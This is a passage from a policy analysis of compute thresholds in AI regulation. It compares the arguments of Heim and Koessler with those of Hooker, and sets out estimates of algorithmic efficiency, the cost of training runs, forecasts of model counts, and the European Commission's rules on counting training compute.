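Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds partly because they are hard to evade. A developer using a given training method can get below the threshold by training less, but this produces a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. If the threshold were a test score instead, a developer might get below it by lowering the score without changing anything else. The argument does not cover better training methods, which Heim and Koessler call progress rather than evasion, even though they can also keep a capable model below the compute threshold.

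They compare compute with several other measures a regulator could use to pick out models.

| Measure | Available before training? | Main problem as a first filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Only loosely related to risk |
| Estimated risk of harm | Not reliably | Little historical data and too many possible scenarios |
| Capability tests | No | Expensive, and experts disagree about which tests are adequate |
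| Number of parameters | Yes | Some designs add parameters without adding much capability |
| Number of users | No | Known only after release |
| Effective compute | No | No agreed way to calculate it |

Several of these measures are more closely related to risk than compute is, but most can't be measured early enough to decide whether a developer should take precautions during training. Heim and Koessler would add them after training, using capability tests to identify the most capable models and user numbers to identify those whose failure could do the most damage.

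They give reasons to move a threshold besides better algorithms and cheaper chips, and they expect the biggest changes to come from learning how dangerous the models are. Governments set the first thresholds as a precaution, without knowing whether models above them were dangerous, so the thresholds should rise if those models turn out to be fairly harmless. Thresholds should also rise, or at least fall more slowly, if AI helps defenders more than attackers. More numerous or more skilled attackers would be a reason to lower them. Regulators might also set a threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would, because developers keep finding ways to improve a model after its main training run.

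The AI Act tells the Commission to consider both algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency" when it amends the threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect that including hardware efficiency was a misunderstanding, because cheaper hardware does not make a model of a given size more dangerous. They also criticise the Act for not listing better knowledge of which models are risky among the factors to consider.

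### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at AI developer Cohere, thinks even a first filter needs a better basis, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for any fixed number. She cites a public ranking of downloadable models, on which the best score for a model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She also notes that Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, an older model with 180 billion.

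These examples are weaker than they look because they compare parameters, while the laws count operations. Llama 3 had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Llama 3 took 7 × 10^23 operations to train and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24, only about five times as many. Both totals were below 10^25. The comparison shows that an older model can use more compute and still be worse, but not that a small model could match the leading ones of 2024.

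Hooker's point about prediction is harder to answer. To justify a threshold, a government would need to know which dangerous abilities appear at which size. *Scaling laws* predict how well a model will guess the next word in a text. They are much less reliable at predicting whether it can perform a particular task, and researchers often derive them from fewer than 100 models. Hooker acknowledges exceptions such as coding, which has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. But nobody had shown that biological or cyber risks increase sharply at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The harms that researchers had linked to size, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, already appeared in far smaller models.

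Hooker also finds the unit poorly defined. Some models consist of many "experts", only a few of which process any given word, and the laws did not specify whether to count the training of all of them. A product may combine several models that are each below the threshold. Two models can have the same operation count even though only one had safety training. A single threshold also treats languages unequally, because a model that covers many languages needs more training to be equally good at each.

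She thinks fixed limits work well when what they measure is stable. Doctors can use the same birth weight for decades to decide which babies need extra care, because birth weights hardly change. But training compute is very unevenly distributed among models, and the distribution shifts every year.

### Percentiles and a risk index

Hooker proposes a relative threshold instead, similar to the EU's definition of poverty risk as an income below 60% of the median. Regulators would rank the models released each year and examine the top 5% to 10%, perhaps comparing biological models only with other biological models. The ranking would use an index of several measures, including tests for the specific harms a government is worried about, and compute would be at most one of those measures. She also wants governments to state which harms they are worried about and to agree on one way of counting operations.

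A percentile threshold would ensure that regulators examine some current models every year, without waiting for one to reach a high threshold. However, the number of models they examine would rise with the number released. If developers release 200 models in a year, the top 5% is ten models, but if they release 2,000 it is 100. A developer also could not be sure before training whether its model would qualify, because that depends on what other developers release. The most capable 5% might all be harmless in one year, while in another year dangerous models might rank just below them.

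In their reply, Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk but say that Hooker misrepresents how the rules use it. The American order mainly required reports, and the AI Act lets a developer contest the presumption. Neither threshold was meant to be permanent, since both the order and the Act let officials change it. Heim and Koessler also expect the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to respond. They write that a threshold could move automatically if it were tied to the largest training run so far, or to a tenth of it, but that officials would still have to adjust the formula as they learned which models were risky.

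Both sides want moving thresholds and several measures. They disagree mainly about what a regulator should do before good tests exist. Hooker's index depends on test results, so it cannot replace compute at the start of training. Heim and Koessler, however, do not supply the evidence for 10^25 or 10^26 that she asks for. Their defence is stronger for reporting duties, where a badly chosen number causes some unnecessary paperwork or delays a warning, than for rules as expensive to follow as SB 1047's.

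### Effective compute

A regulator could try to account for better algorithms by counting *effective compute*, the operations that methods from a reference year would have needed to train an equally good model. If a model took N operations to train, and methods have become A times as efficient since the reference year, its effective compute is N × A. A law could then set a threshold of 10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency, much as governments state prices in the dollars of a given year. The number of actual operations needed to reach the threshold would fall automatically as methods improved.

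A depends on the task. In an invented example, a new model takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The old methods would have needed three times as many operations to match its ability to predict text, and ten times as many to match its score on a programming test. Its effective compute is therefore 6 × 10^25 by the first measure and 2 × 10^26 by the second, so with a threshold of 10^26, the choice of test determines whether the law applies.

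Text prediction improves smoothly and is easy to measure, but it is a weak indicator of danger. Tests of dangerous abilities are more relevant, but scores can jump suddenly. A regulator would also need access to the finished model and perhaps to trade secrets about how the developer trained it. In 2024, Heim and Koessler therefore advised against using effective compute in regulation, though they thought companies could use it internally to decide when to stop and test a model during development. Effective compute also corrects only for algorithms, not for changes in how well society can defend against AI misuse.

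### How to keep a number current

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains how lawmakers could keep an ordinary threshold up to date. Heim is one of its four authors, so it is not an independent assessment of his dispute with Hooker, but it covers legal procedure more than his paper with Koessler does.

It recommends that a legislature give the regulator explicit power to change the threshold. This has become more important in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before it takes effect. Congress could let them put a new threshold into force at once and take comments afterwards. In the 1990s, Congress instead made each increase in the notice level for computers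 wait six months.

The article also recommends regularly reviewing whether a threshold covers too much or too little in practice. In a survey of American agencies, all said periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, especially where the underlying science was changing. Agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a fixed interval, such as "at least every X years". A regulator needs technical staff and data from developers to review thresholds well.

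The executive order set no such interval and called for updates "as needed on a regular basis". The AI Act provides for amending the threshold "when necessary". Only SB 1047 had a fixed timetable, with new regulations every year from 2027. But that timetable applied to the number of operations, which by then would probably no longer have determined which newly trained models the law covered.

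## How fast the training-compute thresholds drift, 2024–2026

When Hooker (2024) and Heim and Koessler (2024) argued about how quickly a compute threshold goes out of date, they had few measurements of the main cause, growing algorithmic efficiency. Several estimates published since then range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. Cheaper chips add another factor of about 1.5 a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

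### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

The older estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a scaling law for a model's error L in guessing the next word:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, and the other letters are constants. To allow for progress, the paper replaces N and D with "effective" amounts that grow by a fixed percentage each year. If a newer model has a lower error than its size and data predict, the paper attributes the difference to better methods. On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given error fell to about a third of its level each year, halving every eight months.

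*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with two similar ones. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a rate of about 4 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a rate of about 3 times a year from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and prices mostly reflect the cost of running a model, not training it.

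Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability through test scores instead of prediction error. A single test is useful for only a few years, because early models all score near zero and later ones near 100%. They therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is now the difficulty of the test, and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability.

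They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues found k by comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families, whose members share a training method and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

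| Family used to find k | k | Yearly factor, most capable models | Yearly factor, models with the best algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 (2–10) | 8 (6–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 (1–10) | 4 (3–6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 (7–50) | 30 (20–40) |

The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, and together they give the headline range of 1 to 50. The range is wide because k divides the exponent and each family has only four models. A modest drop in k, from 0.20 to 0.12, raises the yearly factor from 4 to 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figures but found no good reason to exclude them. The last column follows the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. Its central estimate is a yearly factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

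The highest estimate comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a separate trend for each capability level, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Each trend is a line fitted to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any model before them. In the median trend, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the author's judgment of each trend gives about 60-fold a year, which means the compute needed halves every two months.

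In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, MIRI forecasts a rate of about 20 times for the following year, below the 60 in the title, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. A reader objected in the discussion that later models are more closely tuned to the tests and more likely to have seen the questions. The discussion also covered whether a few unusual models had caused the result. Without those models, three capability levels still gave rates of 16 to 26 times a year.

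### Why catching up is faster than moving ahead

MIRI measured *catch-up progress*, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. *Frontier progress* is the gain from better methods for a developer trying to reach a new capability. Catch-up progress is faster for several reasons. The first developer to reach a capability is usually in a hurry and does not try to minimize compute. Later developers know it can be done, can often read how, and can design a smaller model for it. They may also train on the first model's answers. MIRI's method also picks the model that used the least compute, whoever developed it, while the 6-fold estimate follows the most capable models.

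The catch-up rate is the relevant one for under-inclusion because it determines how soon someone can match today's leading model while staying below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year, which is some evidence that catch-up is fast. Running a model on a consumer graphics card is much easier than training it there, but a model small enough to run on one usually took less compute to train.

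The estimates also differ in period and scope. The 3-fold figure covers only the main training run and stops in 2023, before developers began to train models to reason at length. MIRI's data cover 2023 to 2025 and include the effects of that later training on test scores. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates for the main training run and finds error bars from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Fitting lines to a handful of AI models, as MIRI did, has occasionally produced absurd results, as high as 30,000 times a year. More elaborate statistical models also have weaknesses. One assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that this could have made the measured growth rate up to nine times too high.

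Some efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern language model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, much of the measured progress came from using a few good designs at ever larger scale, and developers who stay small gain less from them. Models below a threshold would then improve more slowly than the average rate implies. Extrapolating the experiment to runs of 10^23 operations gives an efficiency gain of only 2.23 times a year, but the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude.

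Better data is the other likely explanation, and it helps small developers too. Epoch AI's reviewer notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than designs that need scale do. The reviewer's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

### How long a factor of ten lasts

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the 10^26 in President Biden's order. If efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations will take only 10^25 after ln 10 / ln *a* years. The last column below also assumes that chips get cheaper by a factor of 1.49 a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

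| Yearly efficiency gain | Source | Years until a tenth of the operations is enough | Years until a tenth of the money is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The fastest yearly factor in the table is 20 times the slowest, but the longest wait is less than four times the shortest. Even at the slowest rate, the gap between the two thresholds closes in about two years, roughly as long as a legislature may take to pass a law. At 2 times a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the gap would take 3.3 years to close.

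The fastest rates cannot last for long, though. If the compute needed had fallen 60-fold a year from mid-2024 to the end of 2026, a capability that took 10^25 operations would now need only about 3.6 × 10^20, which a single A100 chip can perform in about two weeks at its nominal speed. No known model trained with so little compute comes near the leading models of 2024. At 16-fold a year, the capability would need about 10^22 operations, which also seems too few. The compute needed probably falls very fast soon after a capability first appears, when the record is easy to beat, and more slowly after that. A rate of 3- to 6-fold a year is therefore a safer guide over several years, and the higher rates are more relevant to the first year.

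### What a run at the threshold costs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending. At 49% a year, falling chip prices alone would make a training run ten times cheaper in 5.8 years.

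Few developers publish what a run costs, so the table uses several older figures, reduced at that rate to the end of 2026. DeepSeek priced its V3 run at $2 per chip-hour. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimates 3.6 × 10^25 operations and quotes Amodei as saying that the model cost "a few $10M's", for which the table uses $30 million. For the last row, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of a run of this size at "tens of millions of dollars", and the table uses the low end, $20 million.

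| Basis | 10^25 operations at the time | 10^25 at the end of 2026 | 10^26 at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler's rental price, 2024 | $7 million | $2.6 million | $26 million |
| The same price, with chips at 40% of nominal speed | $12.6 million | $4.6 million | $46 million |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mid-2024 | $8.3 million | $3.1 million | $31 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, late 2024 | $17 million | $7.6 million | $76 million |
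| Epoch AI's description, mid-2025 | $20 million | $11 million | $110 million |

A run at the EU threshold of 10^25 operations thus costs between $3 million and $11 million, and a run at 10^26 costs between $26 million and $110 million. These figures exclude staff, failed attempts and the experiments before a large run. They also depend on rental prices following the performance of new chips, which may not happen while demand exceeds supply. A well-funded start-up can now afford a run at the EU threshold, though most university groups cannot.

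Cheaper chips have moved the thresholds much less than better algorithms have. From mid-2024 to the end of 2026, cheaper chips cut the cost of an operation by a factor of about 2.7. If algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 3 each year, the operations needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 16 over that period. If it improved by a factor of 6 each year, they fell by a factor of 88.

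### The growth of the largest runs

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. This growth came from developers spending about 3.5 times as much on training each year and each dollar buying about 1.5 times as much computing. At that pace, the largest run grows from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in 17 months.

The largest publicly known training run has fallen behind the earlier trend of fivefold growth a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the trend had continued, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 by the end of 2026. Either developers stopped scaling up as quickly or they stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate their totals.

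There is some evidence that developers had reasons not to train larger models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large companies were putting a lot of their compute into experiments on training methods. A larger run also did not guarantee a higher score. Grok 4 was a larger run than GPT-5, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives it 147.4 on Epoch's capabilities index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but its size cannot be inferred from that score because better methods, more compute or both could explain it.

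Growth in training compute may also slow because of limits on run length and chip supply. Training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months by around 2027, beyond which extending them stops making economic sense. Developers would then have to use more chips instead. But the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so runs that grow fivefold a year take up a growing share of it.

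With Grok 4 as the largest training run, the frontier is about 50 times the EU threshold and five times the 10^26 threshold. In 2023 the largest run, Gemini Ultra, was five times the EU threshold and below 10^26.

### Counting the models above each line

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models from 12 developers that it estimated took at least 10^25 operations to train. Only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26. Grok 4, released shortly afterwards, became the third.

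Developers seldom report how much compute they used, so even this count is uncertain. Only nine of the 33 estimates are in Epoch AI's high-precision category. Epoch AI included eight models without a numerical estimate because they performed well and their developers had enough chips. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model may be below 10^26. Epoch AI believes another 22 models are below 10^25, but they might be above it.

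Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many models from their test scores, using models with known compute to work out how much a given score usually takes. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. The method also becomes less accurate as algorithms improve, because new models can reach the same score with less compute, so Epoch AI did not use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Better algorithms therefore make a threshold outdated and also make it harder for outsiders to check which models are above it.

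Counts of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP conflict for spring 2026. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's count rose from 12 on 20 April to more than 30 on 2 May. The rise cannot be real, because Epoch AI had already found more than 30 such models by June 2025. The figure of 12 might be a count of developers, since the 2025 list has 12 of them, but Tech Jack Solutions gives no working source for either number. The same page puts the growth of training compute at 44-fold a year, while Epoch AI's own dashboard puts it at fivefold.

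During 2024, developers announced about two new models a month trained with more than 10^25 operations. If they had kept up that pace after mid-2025, the total at the end of 2026 would be about 70.

### Forecasts of the count to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They first projected the total computing power that AI work would use. Past data suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, and a separate forecast suggested 3.4. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, for an average of about 4.1 times a year.

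They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The rest would go to running models and research experiments. The largest training run of each year would use between 5% and 50% of the training share. To divide that share among models of different sizes, they used a pattern from 2017 to 2023, in which models within a factor of ten of the largest run took about 90% of all training compute. They then ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

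The table gives their median forecasts and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of the results. The first two columns are running totals, and the last counts only models released that year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
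| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

More models pass a fixed threshold each year than the year before. At 10^25 FLOP, the median forecast is 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run's compute would cover about 15 new models every year, so a regulator could plan its staff around a steady caseload. The forecast range is still wide, so a regulator that hired for 15 models might face 30.

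Kumar and Manning's forecast matched past counts well. It gave 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had found 24. For 2020 to 2023, every observed count was inside the predicted range. That test is easier to pass than it sounds, because they built the method with data from the same years and some of the ranges were very wide. For 2023, the method predicted between 36 and 128 models above 10^23, and the actual number was 54.

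Later counts give the predictions mixed support. The 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025 were already within the range predicted for the end of that year. The three known models above 10^26 were at the bottom of the predicted range. Kumar and Manning expected at least 12 by the end of 2026, but nobody has published a count that could test this.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers with a different method, though the two forecasts are not independent because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, and then how many models would cluster below it. Its main scenario has about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off and only a few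 developers stay near the frontier, has about 10 by 2027. The count of known models so far looks closer to the conservative scenario.

Neither forecast is a count of the models a particular law covers. Both leave out models that are not notable enough for the database, and either count a model and its later refinements as one or leave the refinements out. But they include models sold only in China, which European law would not cover.

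In 2024, Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 operations that year if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. The first model known to do so, Grok-3, came out in February 2025.

### Capable models below 10^25

When the EU chose its threshold, GPT-4 was the best-known model above it. Developers have since released many open-weight models that took less compute to train than GPT-4 and do better on common tests. The table compares some of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which guessing gives 25%. For DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-5, the operation counts are the usual estimates from parameters and training data, counting only the parameters that process each token. The figures leave out later training that teaches a model to reason.

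| Model | Release | Open-weight? | Operations | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 2.1 × 10^25 | under 40% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | No | 1.6 × 10^25 | about 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | Yes | 4.8 × 10^24 | about 71% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Yes | 3.0 × 10^24 | about 75% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | Yes | 3 × 10^23 | about 72% |
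| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Yes | 6.8 × 10^24 | about 86% |

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the smallest model in the table, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, a model from 2020. That is 3% of the EU threshold and about a sixty-seventh of the compute used to train GPT-4. At the prices above, that much compute now costs between $80,000 and $330,000. If gpt-oss-20b were only as capable as GPT-4, the compute needed for that level of capability would have fallen 5.7-fold a year between the two releases, close to the central estimate of Ho and colleagues.

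A single test cannot establish how capable a model is. Developers prepare their models for well-known tests, and several of the newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which GPT-4 did not. Small models also tend to know fewer facts. But the result does not depend on a single developer or method, and Epoch AI (2026) also describes Chinese open-weight models catching up with American ones released only months before.

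GPT-4 now seems fairly harmless, so models below the threshold that surpass it are a more serious concern than cheap models that match it. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, where Epoch AI placed it six to seven months behind the leading closed models. If Z.ai trained it on about the same scale as GLM-5, it used fewer than 10^25 operations, as GLM-5 did. The EU threshold would then miss a model close to the frontier in one of the areas that most worries regulators, while still covering GPT-4.

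Lowering the threshold far enough to cover these models would bring in many others. A limit of 10^24 operations would cover every open-weight model in the table except gpt-oss-20b. A limit of 10^23 would cover that too, but Epoch AI had found at least 324 models above 10^23 by May 2025. Tying the threshold to the largest run would miss more of the capable models. A threshold of one-tenth of Grok 4's training compute, for example, would be 5 × 10^25 operations, more than seven times what GLM-5 took.

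## Capability gained outside the counted training run, 2024–2026

A count of training operations can miss capability even when efficiency does not improve, because it covers only one developer's training of one model. The same model may solve harder problems if its user lets it compute for longer. It may have learned from a larger model whose training the count excludes, or another company may have improved it after release. Developers have also added a second kind of training, reinforcement learning, which has so far added more capability per operation than the first kind.

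### More computation when the model is used

Running a finished model is called *inference*. A user can use more computation for inference by letting the model write out a longer chain of reasoning, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the most common answer. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, with six attempts per puzzle. With the same training but 1,024 attempts per puzzle, it scored 87.5%, using about 172 times as much computation.

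Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model computes more for each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and whether the smaller model uses less compute in total depends on how many answers the user wants. If the large model uses 10^16 operations per answer and the small one needs 10^18 to do as well, the small model saves 9.9 × 10^25 operations in training but uses an extra 9.9 × 10^17 for every answer. It therefore uses less compute in total for the first 100 million answers. A company with a popular chatbot would soon pass that number, but a group that wants a few thousand answers about how to attack a power grid never would, so extra inference is most attractive to the kind of user regulators worry about.

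Inference is also quickly becoming cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

The AI Act and President Biden's revoked order both tied duties to training compute. Ansari notes that neither tied any to inference. Limits on chip exports do restrict inference, because they limit the computing power a buyer has for any purpose. Ansari examines 20 ways to monitor or control inference and finds that commercial technology already supports 15 of them. But these methods depend largely on the company that hosts the model, and none is adequate against a capable state that runs models itself. They are also less effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines.

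### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

*Pre-training* teaches a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In *reinforcement learning*, the model then attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, often from a program that checks the answer. This training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

DeepSeek made R1-Zero, released in January 2025, by applying reinforcement learning to the pre-trained version of its V3 model. This raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%, and a majority vote among many attempts raised it to about 87%. The reinforcement learning took about 100,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for V3.

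Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) generalises from results like this. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much computation on pre-training as on everything after it. With the new methods, a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training now takes $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough, because it rests on limited data and varies from test to test. If it is right, a model that would have needed 5 × 10^25 operations now needs about 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold. (Some of this gain is already in the efficiency estimates that use recent test scores, so the two should not be multiplied together.)

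Epoch AI uses this to explain why, in its assessment, GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Each previous generation of GPT had taken about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the pattern.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI improved its models more by spending an extra dollar on reinforcement learning than by spending it on pre-training. Applying the new reinforcement learning methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more good practice problems than OpenAI had. OpenAI was also short of time because Anthropic's models were better at programming. It therefore pushed reinforcement learning as far as it could on a smaller model.

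The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total computation to develop than GPT-4.5 did.

Epoch AI did not expect the decline to last. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and further increases would then noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but there seems to be no public estimate of its training compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the prediction.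 There also seem to be no public estimates for the other closed flagship models of 2026.

### What the European Commission counts

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training but does not list what this includes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), developers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment. The guidelines do not bind developers, but they describe how the Commission will enforce the Act. The Commission has had the power to fine model developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

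| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the new model reuses | Yes |
| Generating training data that anyone can access | No |
| Training the larger model that a small one learns from | No |
| Training a separate model to score the main model's attempts | No |
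| Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Answering users after release | No |

If a model generates 100 examples and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 examples counts. This matters for reinforcement learning, where generating attempts can take more computation than learning from them. California's frontier AI law likewise counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer that shifts effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning must therefore still count those operations, though it may need far fewer of them.

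The European Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. It accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used slightly more than 10^25. The developer has to make its first estimate before pre-training starts and keep tracking the total afterwards, because later training can push a model over the threshold.

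The guidelines also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations. The Commission will usually treat a model as *general-purpose* if its training took more than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of such models have to document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The draft had proposed 10^22, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised the number after deciding that the smallest models in its original sample, which academic groups and non-profits had built for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

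The threshold of 10^23 operations is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose, because the classification also depends on what the model can do. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if its training used fewer than 10^23.

### Learning from a larger model

In *distillation*, a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher" and gains some of what the teacher learned without repeating the teacher's training. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 answers, most of them written by R1. The student scored 73% on the mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47%.

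The EU counts the computation used to train the student and, unless the teacher's answers are public, the computation used to write them. It does not count the teacher's training, which is by far the largest part. Before the guidelines appeared, Harned described in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* how a company could use this omission. The company trains a teacher with more than 10^25 operations, never offers it in the EU, and sells Europeans a student that is nearly as capable but took less than 10^25. Harned acknowledges that the Commission could still classify the student as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. The Commission might also be able to apply its rules to the teacher, because the guidelines treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product it sells. It is not clear whether training a student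 counts as such work.

Counting the teacher's entire total toward the student model would cause the opposite error. A small model for mobile phones would then count as a systemic risk even if it had kept little of its teacher's ability.

### Modifying another developer's model

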